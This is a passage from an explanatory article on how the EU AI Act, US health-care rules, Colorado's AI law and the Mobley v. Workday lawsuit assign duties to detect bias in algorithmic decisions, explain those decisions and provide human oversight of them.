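Two of the conditions could hinder good testing. The ban on access by other parties may make it difficult to hire an outside auditor, which a small hospital without statisticians would probably need. The duty to delete the data after a correction could make it harder to check whether the correction has lasted. In Amsterdam, the bias reversed when the corrected model went into live use.

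Developers of high-risk systems will have a duty to look for bias. Deployers are permitted to look for it, but the new article states that it creates no obligation for them, even though they often have the outcomes of live cases, which the developer may never see. Even with permission, an employer that has never asked applicants about their ethnicity will have no ethnicity data to analyse.

### Explaining a decision without the evidence

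Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people significantly affected by certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article by Piernot and Ana Jankov, argues that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A company may log what it sent to an AI service and what came back, but not the model version, the threshold or the later processing that shaped the result. If the vendor has since updated the model, it may be impossible to work out why the system rejected a particular applicant.

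The AI Act helps with this to some extent by requiring high-risk systems to produce logs. But deployers have to keep only the logs under their control, and a vendor that runs the software on its own servers may hold the rest. A careful deployer can use its contract to require version records and notice of changes to the software. Some deployers do not realise they need their own evidence. In a guide published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one adviser lists "That is the vendor's job" as a misconception among deployers.

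Even a complete record of one decision may not reveal a failure. A hospital could explain truthfully that its algorithm passed over a patient because the patient's predicted cost was low, without revealing the bias. National bodies that enforce equality law may be able to help, because the amended Act lets them request documents through the regulator if they need them for their work. They could also combine complaints from different people.

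### The dispute over human oversight

Ben Green makes the strongest criticism of rules like Article 14 in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, and shifts the blame for mistakes from agencies and vendors to frontline staff.

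Green would put the burden on the institution instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency adopted the system.

Other critics find the rules vague. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) objected that the draft paid little attention to what overseers would be responsible for. McClune's *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) complains that nobody says how to provide the required oversight or who the overseer is. That complaint is a little unfair to the final Act, which requires the deployer to choose the overseer and give that person authority. But the Act does not state how many cases one person can oversee or how many errors they should catch.

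There is also a good case for the rules. *Recital 73*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the Act's reasons for Article 14. The aims include ensuring that people use a system as intended and that someone deals with its effects throughout its life. The IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* traces similar aims to principles that the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. These aims do not require an overseer to find a statistical fault without help.

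A legal right to overrule a system also has value. Idaho's appeal staff thought that questioning the state's formula was beyond both their authority and their expertise, and a rule like Article 26 would have addressed the problem of authority. Oversight can also work when the overseer has independent evidence about the case. Overseers are not the only safeguard under the Act, because Article 14 is meant particularly for risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements.

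Green's criticism is most convincing for systems such as fraud scores, where staff have almost nothing to compare the score with. The Act could partly address this criticism by requiring evidence that oversight works. For example, a deployer could give staff past cases with known errors and count how many errors they catch. If they caught few, the deployer would have to rely on other safeguards or not use the system.

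### American rules for health care

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department, HHS, applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers anything used to support clinical decisions, including paper triage flowcharts, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

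Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Many clinical models use age, so the duty is broad. But hospitals identify these tools by their inputs, so one that checked the care-management algorithm for race would have found nothing. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a tool, but does not specify how the hospital should find the problem.

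In October 2025, a federal court struck down provisions of the 2024 rule on gender identity (HHS press release, 2026). HHS confirmed in a formal notice in June 2026 that the other provisions remain in force, so the duty on decision tools still applies, but it is unclear how actively HHS will enforce it. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that the department had changed its priorities, reorganised and removed some of its online guidance.

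A separate federal rule requires certified health-records software to make descriptions of predictive tools available. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users must be able to read, on the screen or through a link, a plain-language description of the tool's output, its intended use, uses it is unsuitable for, and its training and test data. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the official guide to the requirement, explicitly includes predictive tools.

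The rule has a wide reach because certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*. It also comes closer than most laws to informing operators directly. But a description written for every customer cannot show how the tool performs on one ward, and staff have to find time to open it.

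HHS has proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would remove the requirement for these descriptions, often called model cards, from the certification programme, according to an analysis on Mondaq. Comments on the proposal closed on 27 February 2026. The requirement stands until HHS completes such a change. Hospitals that want to keep the information could ask for it in their contracts.

### Colorado's law and the case against Workday

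Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the original law required organisations to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026. In May the governor signed a replacement that focuses mainly on notifying people.

Colorado's new AI law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It will cover automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Developers and deployers will have to document and pass on the categories of training data, the system's limits and the inputs used for decisions, according to another analysis on Mondaq.

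The replacement dropped the duties to run a risk-management programme and assess a system's impact every year, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain. The yearly assessments would have given deployers a regular chance to find bias or distribution shift. The new law usefully prevents a company from using a contract to make someone else pay for its own discriminatory use of these tools. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it.

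Applicants can still sue under older federal laws, and one case may decide whether they can sue the vendor as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday. Every application failed, often within minutes, according to Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026). In 2023 Mobley sued Workday, arguing that it had acted as the employers' agent.

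The court rejected a separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it let the agent argument go forward because it was plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). On this view, a company may be responsible if its software sorts applicants, but not if it only sells a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort them.

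In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed provisionally on behalf of a group, the law firm Maynard Nexsen reports. HR Dive reports that Workday has since argued that US age-discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a practice that unintentionally disadvantages older people, a position two federal appeals courts have taken. The rulings on the agent argument decide only which claims can proceed, not whether the software discriminated.

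If the agent argument succeeds, it will put legal pressure on vendors. They are best placed to look for bias because they can compare results across many employers, and they can also correct their models. Employers would still be responsible for their own hiring.

### Who has to look, and what they can see

| Rule | Who has to look for failures | Information it provides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, main duties from December 2027 | Developers before and after sale; deployers during use | Instructions for deployers, technical documents for regulators, notice for people affected |
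| Section 1557, in force | Hospitals and other federally funded health providers | No new right to the developer's records |
| US rule on health-records software, with removal proposed | Nobody has to test the tool on local patients | Plain-language descriptions for users |
| Colorado's law, due in January 2027 | No yearly assessment by deployers | Developers' documentation for deployers, notice for people affected |
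| US discrimination lawsuits | In practice, the people who sue | Records that a court orders the other side to disclose |

These rules differ in how they treat an organisation that never checked for failures. Under the EU Act, a deployer must suspend a system once it has reason to suspect a risk, so running no tests may delay that duty. If the system's instructions required tests, the deployer has broken the rules anyway. If they did not, a regulator may struggle to prove that the deployer should have known of the risk.

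Where American law on unintentional discrimination applies, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group without a good business reason, even if the employer did not know about or intend the effect. This gives employers a reason to test for bias early. But a test that finds bias can become evidence in a lawsuit, and an employer that fears this may prefer not to test.
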